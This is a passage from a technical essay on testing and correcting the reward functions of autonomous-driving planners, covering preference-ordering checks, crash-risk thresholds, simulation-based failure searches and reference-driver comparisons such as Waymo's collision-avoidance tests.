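Comparisons based on a single score are less reliable than they appear. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates extended scores from before and after a correction to the forgiveness rule, because the two aren't directly comparable. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a software library can affect the result, and discourage developers from reporting unofficial scores. The playback results are a bigger problem, because training helped a planner in one simulator and harmed the same planner in another.

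Comfort can't outweigh safety when the outcome is certain, because no amount of comfort can raise a score of zero. But a planner has to act before it knows whether the pedestrian will step back. Suppose carrying on scores 1 if the pedestrian clears the road and 0 if the car hits them, while braking scores 0.51 either way. Carrying on has the higher expected score until the chance of a collision reaches 49%. If braking counts as full progress whenever the pedestrian stays in the road, the threshold is still about 37%.

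Most of the points this manoeuvre loses are for lost progress. An evasive action that fails only the comfort check loses a sixth of the score, so it raises the expected score only if it removes a collision risk of more than 17%. Using the safety checks as multipliers therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and comfort, and the resulting thresholds are much too high for a risk of hitting a pedestrian.

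The evidence on collisions is also weaker than the evidence on staying in the drivable area. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1 stayed on the road in 98% of nuPlan scenarios, up from about 94%. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell by 0.004 in recorded traffic and rose by 0.010 in traffic that reacted to it, but neither change was statistically clear. A collision multiplies the reward by zero, just as leaving the road does, so the penalty alone was not enough to produce a measurable improvement in collision avoidance.

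## Testing the objective before it is used

Zhu and colleagues found the problems in the previous section by running finished planners in several simulators. An engineer can find many flaws much earlier, without training or driving anything, by writing out two trajectories, scoring both with the objective, and checking that the better trajectory gets the better score.

### Eight checks on a reward

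Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for rewards and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail and wrote to the researchers for information missing from the publications. The table follows the 2023 journal version of their paper.

| Check | What to look for | Rewards or publications with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
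| Preference ordering | A worse trajectory with a higher score | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the score | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
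| Trial-and-error design | Repeated changes to the reward until the trained car behaves well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of, say, the discount factor or the rules for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. For example, a designer can find a good reward by trial and error, but it may suit only the situations in which they tried it, and those seldom include emergencies.

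The shaping rewards included penalties for changing lanes and for steering anything but straight ahead, both of which add to the total penalty for manoeuvring. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight of the 13 publications that used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the rewards for outcomes or discussed whether shaping changed which policy was best, although some shaping methods leave the best policy unchanged.

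The result for missing attributes is the most subjective. Knox and colleagues drew up their own list of what a driving reward should cover, including fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car, and judged that every reward omitted at least one item.

### Crashing or staying parked

The preference-ordering check needs a pair of trajectories that people clearly rank. If they consider A worse than B, the return G should agree:

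A is worse than B ⇔ G(A) < G(B)

If the objective ranks even one pair wrongly, it is flawed. A single error doesn't show how serious the flaw is, but an error on a pair that people feel strongly about is unlikely to be harmless.

Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway through the trip. They could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the drive that crashed the higher return. The table shows four of the nine.

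| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so driving half of a 1 km trip earns 500 points. Wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. In the 2020 reward, most of the difference comes from the parked car, which misses its target speed and so loses about 17 points a second until a six-minute time limit runs out.

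These calculations depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they leave out discounting. Discounting would usually favour the crash even more, because the car collects its progress rewards before it hits anything. One of the seven failures should be exempt because its reward was for a racing video game.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still accept a very high risk of crashing. To measure this, Knox and colleagues use three trajectories, with A the worst and C the best, and find the probability p at which the reward is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A or C:

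G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Here A is the crash, B is staying parked and C is a completed trip. In this formula, p is the probability that the trip goes well, so the probability of a crash is 1 − p.

For the junction reward, the equation is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert this to a distance:

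km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length in km

The 0.5 accounts for the half trip the car covers before it crashes. With a trip of about 20 metres, a crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under the junction reward. The figure is one every 1.02 km for the only other reward that passed the ordering check, which comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States, which works out to roughly 2,000 km per crash. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager would be acceptable.

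The comparison is rough, but the differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. The estimate multiplies the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol, and police reports miss many small bumps that a reward would count. The LeTS-Drive and junction tasks also consist almost entirely of junctions and bends, where there should be more crashes per kilometre than on a whole trip.

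If a parked car scores zero, driving earns r points per kilometre and a collision loses K points, then driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car averages more than K/r kilometres between crashes. The CARLA reward gives about 1,000 points per kilometre, so its collision penalty would have to be about 2 million points just to raise that threshold to about 2,000 kilometres, the average distance between crashes for a drunk teenage driver.

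Choosing a better target than the teenager is harder. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that existing vehicle safety standards don't define safety in a way designers can apply to a reward.

### Would a large penalty stop the car from learning?

The main objection to such a large penalty is that a car crashes constantly early in training, so it would learn not to move. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they set their lane-departure penalty too high.

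Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen, and note that not driving would be correct because the car isn't yet safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A penalty low enough for early training becomes too low once the car can drive, and the definition of good driving shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

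This reply is sensible, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it and list a demonstration as future work. Later self-play results suggest that a low collision penalty is often less harmful than the indifference points imply. Cornelisse and colleagues set the penalty below the reward for arriving, yet few of their cars collided. When a car can avoid a crash without losing much progress, even a small penalty favours avoiding it. The size of the penalty matters most when safety requires giving up a lot of progress or comfort, as in an emergency stop.

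### Rewards published since the survey

The survey covers rewards published by 2021, so its counts don't describe current practice. The same arithmetic still shows problems in some later rewards. Under the 2022 reward by Gao and colleagues, driving at 8 m/s offsets the collision penalty in 2.5 seconds. Without discounting, a car that drives for longer than that before crashing scores higher than one that stays parked.

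*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same weights for speed and collisions, but also subtracts 200 points for each step in which the time to collision with a vehicle ahead is below a threshold. Each such step cancels the reward from 25 steps of driving at 8 m/s, which makes crashing into another vehicle much less rewarding. The penalty doesn't appear to cover pedestrians.

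*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a reward of 1.5 points per unit of forward progress and a penalty of 5 points for a collision. If the units are metres, the points earned by driving about 3.3 metres before a crash cancel the penalty.

The reward by Cornelisse and colleagues passes the original test because it gives nothing for half a trip, but it fails if the crash in the test is one where the car then continues to its destination. The result can therefore depend on which crash the engineer chooses. A few examples can't show how common these flaws are now, but they do show that researchers kept publishing rewards with them after the survey.

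### Pairs of trajectories for an emergency

The parked-car test checks only whether the car should set out. Testing evasive action requires pairs of trajectories that begin with the car already moving towards a hazard.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre travelled. It subtracts 0.5 times the deceleration squared for each second of braking, 40 points for swerving out of the lane, and a fixed penalty K for a collision, which ends the run. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the reward covers the next four seconds. In each pair below, the trajectory that people would prefer comes first.

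| Pair | Scores with K = 100 | Scores with K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian 20 m ahead, or hit them | −46 and −80: right | −46 and −9,980: right |
| Swerve into an empty lane, or hit them | 20 and −80: right | 20 and −9,980: right |
| Stop, or carry on with a 50% chance of hitting them | −46 and −10: **wrong** | −46 and −4,960: right |
| Brake before an unavoidable impact 10 m ahead, or hit at full speed | −118 and −90: **wrong** | −10,018 and −9,990: **wrong** |
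| Carry on along an empty road, or stop hard | 60 and −46: right | 60 and −46: right |

With the smaller penalty, the flaw appears only when the collision is uncertain. By the indifference formula, the car carries on until the chance of hitting the pedestrian reaches 76%. With the larger penalty, this threshold falls to about 1%. Test pairs in which the car either evades or certainly hits somebody don't expose any flaw.

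The unavoidable-impact case exposes a different flaw, which the larger penalty doesn't fix. The empty-road pair tests for the opposite mistake, because an objective that always favoured stopping would get the other braking pairs right.

The larger penalty also passes the parked-car test on a 1 km trip, but by the shortcut above, it still makes a crash every 10 km acceptable. An engineer needs both kinds of test because a reward can pass either one and fail the other.

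LeTS-Drive and the junction reward were the two that ranked the crash below staying parked, but only LeTS-Drive scores a slower crash above a faster one when the impact is unavoidable. In the weights that Knox and colleagues list, LeTS-Drive subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v, and only 0.1 for each step of acceleration or braking. Slowing from 15 to 8 m/s before the impact therefore cuts the collision penalty by about 160,000 points and adds less than one point in braking penalties. The junction reward subtracts a fixed 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Braking delays the impact by 0.2 seconds, so the slower crash scores 0.01 lower than the faster one.

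A useful test of how an objective handles swerving is to compare its scores for driving onto an empty verge and hitting a pedestrian. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) treats a collision and leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre as the same failure event. If every such failure gets the same return, driving that far onto the verge scores the same as hitting the pedestrian. This kind of comparison works only if people agree on which outcome is worse. They probably would about an empty verge, but perhaps not about a swerve that puts a cyclist at slight risk to protect the passengers.

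Engineers can also automate part of this work with a model checker, software that examines every state a formal model can reach. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses one. Its reward ranks safety first, then progress, then comfort, and stops accumulated rewards from exceeding the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Model checking is more thorough than testing a handful of pairs, but it covers only the conditions somebody has written into the model.

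### Scoring agreement over many pairs

Five pairs are easy to read one by one, but a hundred are not. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) combine them into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. In the emergency table, the reward with the smaller penalty ranks three pairs the same way as the person and two the opposite way, so its coefficient is 0.2. The coefficient for the reward with the larger penalty is 0.6.

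Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw the returns for each pair of trajectories, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Spacecraft trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is large, but the study was very small and did not test driving.

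The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a drawback when testing evasive action. A reward that gets 95 ordinary pairs right and five emergency pairs wrong still scores 0.9, so it is safer to report the emergency pairs separately.

### Turning preferences into constraints on the weights

Brown, Schneider and colleagues showed in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021) how to turn preferences into a short test for any reward built as a weighted sum. Let Φ(A) be the list of feature totals for trajectory A, such as its collisions, braking and distance, and let w be the list of weights. The return is w · Φ(A), which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. Preferring A to B then requires

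w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

This is a linear constraint on the weights. In the example reward, let K be the collision penalty, m the penalty per unit of squared braking and g the reward per metre. Stopping for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead involves 120 units of braking and 14 metres of travel, while hitting them involves one collision and 20 metres. Preferring the stop therefore means

K > 120m + 6g

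Preferring the stop to a 50% chance of a collision gives a stricter constraint:

K > 240m + 52g

If m and g are positive, any weights that satisfy the stricter constraint also satisfy the other one, so the test can leave out the pair with the certain collision. Preferences can also set an upper limit on K. If the tester thinks the car should carry on when the chance of a collision is only 0.1%, K must be less than about 1,000 × (120m + 46g). With m = 0.5 and g = 1, K must lie between 172 and about 106,000.

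Each constraint rules out some of the possible weights, and the weights that remain form the acceptable region. Brown and colleagues remove the constraints that don't affect the region's boundary, which makes the test much shorter. An engineer who knows a planner's weights can check them directly against the remaining constraints. Otherwise, the engineer can check which trajectory the planner scores higher in each remaining pair.

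People are often unsure about nearly equal pairs, and misjudging them does little harm. The approximate version of the test therefore drops any question where the estimated difference in return is below a chosen tolerance.

### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried the approximate test in a driving simulation with one other car. An algorithm chose pairs of trajectories, and a simulated human with a known reward picked the better one in each pair. The researchers used these answers as a test to classify other rewards as aligned or misaligned with the simulated human's.

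The best tests were 100% accurate, including one with only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated human had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers barely improved accuracy.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated human's reward used the same features as the rewards being tested. The researchers also defined a reward as aligned if it gave the right answers to the full set of more than 1,000 questions, so the short test only had to predict the results of a longer test of the same kind.

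A pilot study with human preferences reached 72% accuracy, the best result across the tolerances the researchers tried. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned rewards. The researchers also supplied the preferences themselves.

Another weakness of the pilot is that it could have counted a reward as aligned even if the reward ranked emergency manoeuvres badly. The researchers decided whether a reward was truly aligned by judging whether the best trajectory it produced seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this doesn't examine situations a reasonable driver would rarely reach, which include many emergencies.

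Overall accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although rejecting a good objective wastes an engineer's time and passing a bad one could put it on the road. Raising the tolerance removes questions, so more objectives pass, including more bad ones.

### When the planner doesn't follow its objective

The method assumes a rational agent, one that always chooses an action with the highest expected return under its reward. Real planners only approximate this. PDM-Closed, for example, scores only a limited set of proposals, so it could rank every pair in the emergency table correctly and still miss a manoeuvre it never generated.

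An engineer testing a trained policy may have no scores to compare and be able to check only what the car would do in a given situation. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible in this case. They propose shorter tests that check the car's action in carefully chosen situations, but a misaligned policy can sometimes pass them, so a correct objective does not guarantee correct driving.

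### When impact speed is missing

The method also assumes that the person and the planner describe trajectories with the same features. Suppose those features don't include impact speed. In the pair with the unavoidable impact, both trajectories then contain one collision and 10 metres of travel, and they differ only in about 55 units of braking. K and g cancel out, and preferring the softer impact requires

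−55m > 0

This holds only if m is negative, which would turn the braking penalty into a bonus. But the same person presumably also prefers a gentle stop at a red light to a hard one, which requires m to be positive, so no set of weights satisfies both preferences.

An engineer who includes the pair learns from this contradiction that the objective needs another feature and that more tuning won't help. If they add a penalty of q times the squared impact speed, the constraint becomes 160q > 55m. With m = 0.5, any q above about 0.17 makes braking score higher.

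The simulated humans in the driving experiment could not have revealed this kind of problem. If a simulated human's reward leaves out impact speed and penalises braking, the simulated human will rate a full-speed impact as better than one slowed by braking. A planner with the same flaw will pass the test because it gives the same answer.

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, but argue that the features can be complicated and that a neural network can learn them. Even if the features don't match perfectly, the test can still be useful when a weighted sum of them approximates the person's reward. However, no such sum would get the unavoidable impact right while still penalising hard braking. They also note that other researchers have developed robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's answers, and then ask what is missing. That could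 work for impact speed, but only if somebody first asks a person to compare a soft impact with a hard one.

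## Searching for situations in which the objective fails

The tests in the previous section only work if somebody thinks of the right pair of trajectories. An engineer who never pictures a child running out from behind a double-parked car won't write a test for it. Software can generate traffic situations instead, usually in a simulator, but it needs a target to search for. If the target is badly chosen, the search will find crashes that have little to do with the planner's objective.

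### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually revise a reward each time a new situation produces bad driving, but at every stage the planner treats the current weights as exactly what they want. He and Dragan drop that assumption. Their method, Assisted Reward Design, treats the written reward as a proxy, which is evidence about the true reward and is reliable only in the scenes the designer has looked at. The software keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each reward that might be the true one. It updates the belief by assuming that designers are competent but imperfect:

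P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R)

R is the return, measured by the true reward, from driving according to the proxy in the designer's scenes. A larger β means the software treats the designer as more reliable.

The stop for an object 20 metres ahead, where braking loses 60 points, illustrates this. The example assumes that the software assigns equal probability to true collision penalties of 100 and 10,000, that β is 0.1, and that the designer's weights can only make the car brake or carry on.

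If the software proposes a scene with a certain collision, the designer will almost surely make the car brake under either penalty, and that answer raises the belief in the larger penalty from 50% to just over 50%. In a scene with a 30% chance of a collision, a designer whose true penalty was 100 would make the car brake only about 5% of the time. If the designer does make it brake, the belief in the larger penalty rises to about 95%.

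The software therefore calculates how much the designer's answer to each candidate scene should reduce its uncertainty about the reward on average, and proposes the scene with the largest expected reduction. The designer watches the car drive there, writes a revised reward, and the cycle repeats. He and Dragan represented this uncertainty with 500 sampled rewards and compared 64 randomly drawn scenes at a time, which took about four minutes per proposal.

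### Simulated designers and 14 experts

He and Dragan tested the method on a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The self-driving car had to merge into the leftmost lane. Its reward had six terms, covering speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to cars, closeness to obstacles and staying inside the road's edges.

The first experiments used simulated designers, whose true reward was known. Over nine rounds, the scenes the method proposed led to better rewards than random scenes or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had solved. One scene the method proposed was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

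As with the simulated human in the previous section, the true reward used the same terms as the proxy, so no scene could have revealed a missing term such as impact speed. The method lets a designer add a term partway through, but the designer has to notice that it is needed.

In a second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution wrote rewards for the same task and revised them over four rounds, producing 36 designs. There was no known true reward to compare against, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting driving broke seven rules, including rules on speeding, collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable control. Rewards designed with the proposed scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

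That count is a poor measure of evasive action. It adds one violation for every time step in which the car breaks a rule, so three steps of uncomfortable braking count for more than one step of contact with another car. He and Dragan kept the rules out of the reward partly because slamming on the brakes can be justified.

In several of the proposed scenes that experts rated most clearly as failures, the car broke no rule, and in three of these it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for high violation counts, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, would have missed these scenes. The near misses are useful for testing evasion because a slightly later start or a slightly faster pedestrian could turn them into crashes.

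### Looking for the most likely crash

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the car's surroundings and is rewarded for causing a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely path to a failure, since engineers can't eliminate every failure and should know which ones to expect. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than an older search technique, and did so more efficiently.

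*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a car approaches a crosswalk. At each step the algorithm chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. It receives the following rewards.

| Event | Reward for the search |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian or comes too close | 0 |
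| Time runs out without a failure | −10,000, and a further −1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian |
| Any other step | A penalty that grows with how unusual the chosen actions are |

The reward is far higher for any crash than for no crash, and it is highest for the least unusual crash. It does not depend on how well the car drove.

In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search returned 25 failures. In each, the front car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came within half a metre of it. Changing the car's objective would not have prevented these failures unless the change taught the car to reverse away from people. The search's reward was also misspecified. It counted any contact, but the engineers wanted to find only contact that better driving would have prevented.

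Corso and colleagues tried two corrections. One gave the search extra reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. Of the 25 failures it then returned, 15 still involved pedestrians approaching the car, but in four the front car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car got too close to the front car.

The other correction counted a crash only if the car had broken Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes unsafe. The car was blameless in most of the crashes found without this correction, but in most of those found with it, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, the car failed to stop at all because of errors in its sensor readings, a perception failure that new weights would not have fixed.

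Keeping only the crashes that the car is to blame for can also hide a missing evasive action. In an example from Corso and colleagues, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. The rules classify the car's behaviour as proper because it was not moving sideways towards the pedestrian, and they would do so even if the car could have moved into an empty lane beside it. NAVSIM's rule on at-fault collisions has the same gap. When searching for failures to evade, it is better to keep every crash that the car could have avoided, whoever caused it.

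Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An engineer could run it on two copies of a planner that differ only in their weights, and any failure it found would be due to the weights.

### Fuzzing with several cars at once

Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs until it fails. *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) applies it to traffic by controlling three cars around the one under test. The three cars first learn to approach the tested car, in about 15 minutes of training. Once one of them is near enough, it follows a set pattern based on real pre-crash situations, such as cutting in and then braking.

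Liang and Zheng compared this with three other ways of controlling the surrounding cars on seven four-lane road layouts. They ran each method 200 times per layout and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a safety violation.

| Control of the surrounding cars | Lowest rate of the seven layouts | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with set patterns | 9.3% | 14.9% |
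| Each car trained separately | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| Genetic algorithm, planned in advance | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Random manoeuvres | 0.1% | 5.4% |

The advantage over separately trained cars was largest at T-junctions, where the rate was 11.1% against 4.7%. It almost disappeared where lanes merged, at 11.1% against 11.0%.

These rates don't measure how often the tested car made a bad choice, because the search will also find crashes that the car could not avoid. The surrounding cars earn reward for enclosing it, which takes away its escape routes. In one crash, it tried to move left to avoid a vehicle cutting in, but two others blocked the way.

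Liang and Zheng also count dangerous, abnormal trajectories as violations. In one, the tested car drove off the road when a vehicle was stopped ahead, another was accelerating from behind and a third was passing quickly. Leaving the road might have been the best choice left, depending on what was beside it. An engineer who lowered the violation rate by penalising such manoeuvres could make the objective worse.

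Five experienced testers rated the scenes for realism, and the median rating was above 4 out of 5 for every layout. They rated a few scenes low, including one where a car stopped suddenly for no visible reason. The driver in the table was IDM, the car-following rule that Corso and colleagues also tested. IDM follows a formula instead of maximising an objective, so neither experiment can show how often an objective is to blame.

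### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

A reference-driver test accounts for unavoidable crashes by simulating a good human driver in the same scene. If the simulated driver would have avoided the collision, the car should have too. UN Regulation No. 157 uses this approach for automated lane keeping. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a car under this regulation should do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and the regulation includes two models of such a driver. The older style of model, developed in Japan, is based on reaction time.

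*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses the simulated driver to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions in three types of scenario. It also notes that the regulation reduces each type to a few numbers in a particular way, without any examination of that choice. The choice matters because a collision may be easier or harder to avoid in the simplified scene than in the real one.

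If the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s², they need 30 metres to stop from 15 m/s. They would therefore hit a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at about 12 m/s, so the collision counts as unpreventable. But a self-driving car that brakes at 8 m/s² almost immediately can stop in about 14 metres. If the test penalises only collisions that the reference driver would have avoided, the car incurs no penalty even if it never brakes. Comparing impact speeds would reveal the failure, because the car would hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s and the reference driver at about 12 m/s.

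### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger test of this kind, which Waymo ran before starting driverless taxi services in San Francisco and Phoenix. The test covers emergencies in which somebody else does something surprising and the car has to respond.

The reference driver is a model called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Its response time is based on data from human drivers and is shorter when the surprising event develops faster. Waymo sets a quicker response, and so a stricter standard, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The test runs the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome, and no real driver watches the road all the time, so NIEON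 is a demanding standard in these respects.

Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and who is involved. In each group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Braking before an unavoidable impact therefore lowers the serious-injury count only if it takes the risk below the threshold, so cutting a child's risk from 40% to 5% would change neither count.

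For the San Francisco and Phoenix services, the test contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. The software passed on both measures, but Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, don't report the margins, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to failing.

Kusano and colleagues avoid filling the test with scenes in which NIEON can easily prevent a collision or has no chance of doing so. To check the mix, they change NIEON's response time and see whether its collision rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add more scenes. This prevents the problem that Corso and colleagues had with stopped cars. Kusano and colleagues argue that the excluded scenes would make no difference because the car and the model would have the same outcome. The outcomes can differ, though, as in the 20-metre example, where the human model hits the pedestrian and a faster-reacting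 car doesn't.

No set of scenarios covers every situation. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these collisions, and 46 of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways.

They also describe a software release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated contacts, but Waymo accepted it because it still met the criteria and they considered braking more cautious than a close pass. This seems reasonable, but the extra contacts could also have been a warning, and only Waymo could examine the scenes. The test is also biased in the other direction. It can make an evasive action look safer than it is, because it doesn't estimate the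 risk that a third vehicle hits the car after it stops or swerves.

### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo has also used a reference driver to assess a real crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo states in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

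On those figures, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with the human driving. A test that only counted collisions would have scored the two the same. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that police reported no injuries, but warns that the comparison is "not that simple".

The comparison covers only the response to a conflict, which is one reason for caution. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding well to one. A careful driver might have passed a double-parked SUV outside a school at less than 17 mph. Comparing the car with a reference driver who starts in the same situation, presumably at the same speed, can't show whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

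In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference model, ReD, developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. It uses active inference, a theory in which people constantly predict what will happen and act to keep surprises small. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares such a model's braking and steering with those of human drivers. The model used the same parameters for a vehicle ahead and an oncoming vehicle drifting across, which is encouraging, but the researchers chose them by hand to reproduce human behaviour in those two scenarios.

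### Working out whether the objective caused a crash

Failing a reference-driver test shows that the car as a whole did badly. To find out whether the objective was responsible, an engineer can change the trajectory that led to the crash just enough to avoid it, then score both versions:

1. Start from the last moment when the car could still have avoided the crash, and find the smallest change in braking or steering that would have done so. If nothing could have, find a change that makes the impact less severe.
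2. Score both trajectories with the planner's objective, using the best estimate of the risk that was possible at the time. If the trajectory that led to the crash scores higher, the objective is at fault.
3. If the safer trajectory scores higher, score both again using the planner's own logged estimate. If the order reverses, perception or prediction gave the planner the wrong information.
4. If the safer trajectory still scores higher, check whether it was among the candidates. If it wasn't, the candidate set was too narrow or the optimiser missed it. If it was, the fault lies in how the software selected the plan or carried it out.

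Using hindsight in the second step can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s hit a pedestrian who had been hesitating 20 metres ahead, and the planner had estimated a 30% chance of a collision. The planner's objective is the example reward from the previous section, with a collision penalty of 100. Braking at 5.9 m/s² is the smallest change that would have left a metre to spare.

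| Collision probability used for scoring | Carry on | Brake at 5.9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with hindsight | −80 | −25 |
| 90% | −66 | −25 |
| 30%, the planner's estimate | 18 | −25 |

The objective should be judged on what the planner could have known at the time, because braking always scores higher once it is known that the pedestrian stepped out. If 30% was the best possible estimate, the objective is at fault, because it ranks a 30% chance of hitting somebody above a firm stop and would not favour braking until the probability reached 61%. If a good forecast from the same sensor data would have given 90%, the immediate cause was the prediction, since the objective would have favoured braking at 90%. The 61% threshold would still need fixing, because it could cause another crash.

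The result also depends on how hard the car brakes in the alternative trajectory. The 8 m/s² stop in the previous section scores −46, and its threshold was 76%. At a collision probability of 70%, carrying on scores −38, which is better than the harder stop but worse than the gentler one. An engineer who tried only the harder stop would wrongly blame the objective for that crash. The safest approach is to try several evasive trajectories and compare the crash with the one that scores best. Replayed traffic also limits the comparison, because a recorded pedestrian can't react to a car that brakes.

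A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no candidate trajectories to inspect. If the safer trajectory has the higher expected return and the car still didn't take it, the likely cause is the training, which may have included too few emergencies.

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) investigated what a simple driving agent had learned from its mistakes. They recorded every update during its training in CARLA, then replayed the record with changes. In a stage with a crossing pedestrian, the original agent reached its goal from 34 of 40 starting positions. When they left out the updates that involved hazards, the resulting agent still reached the goal from 32. When they kept those updates but deleted the penalties, the agent reached it from only 10, and in one example it hit a pedestrian for whom the original had stopped.

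This is good evidence that the penalties themselves shaped the agent's driving. But on a longer route with both a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, either change reduced the agent's successes from 33 to none, so that result doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the experiences. The method also depends on storing the agent's knowledge in a table, which makes an exact replay possible. It doesn't account for how the agent would have explored differently if the penalties had been missing from the start.

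## Correcting the objective without encouraging needless emergencies

If an engineer traces a crash to an objective that penalizes braking too heavily, adding a bonus for evasive action is an obvious but bad fix, because a car can earn the bonus only by being in danger.

### A bonus for every escape

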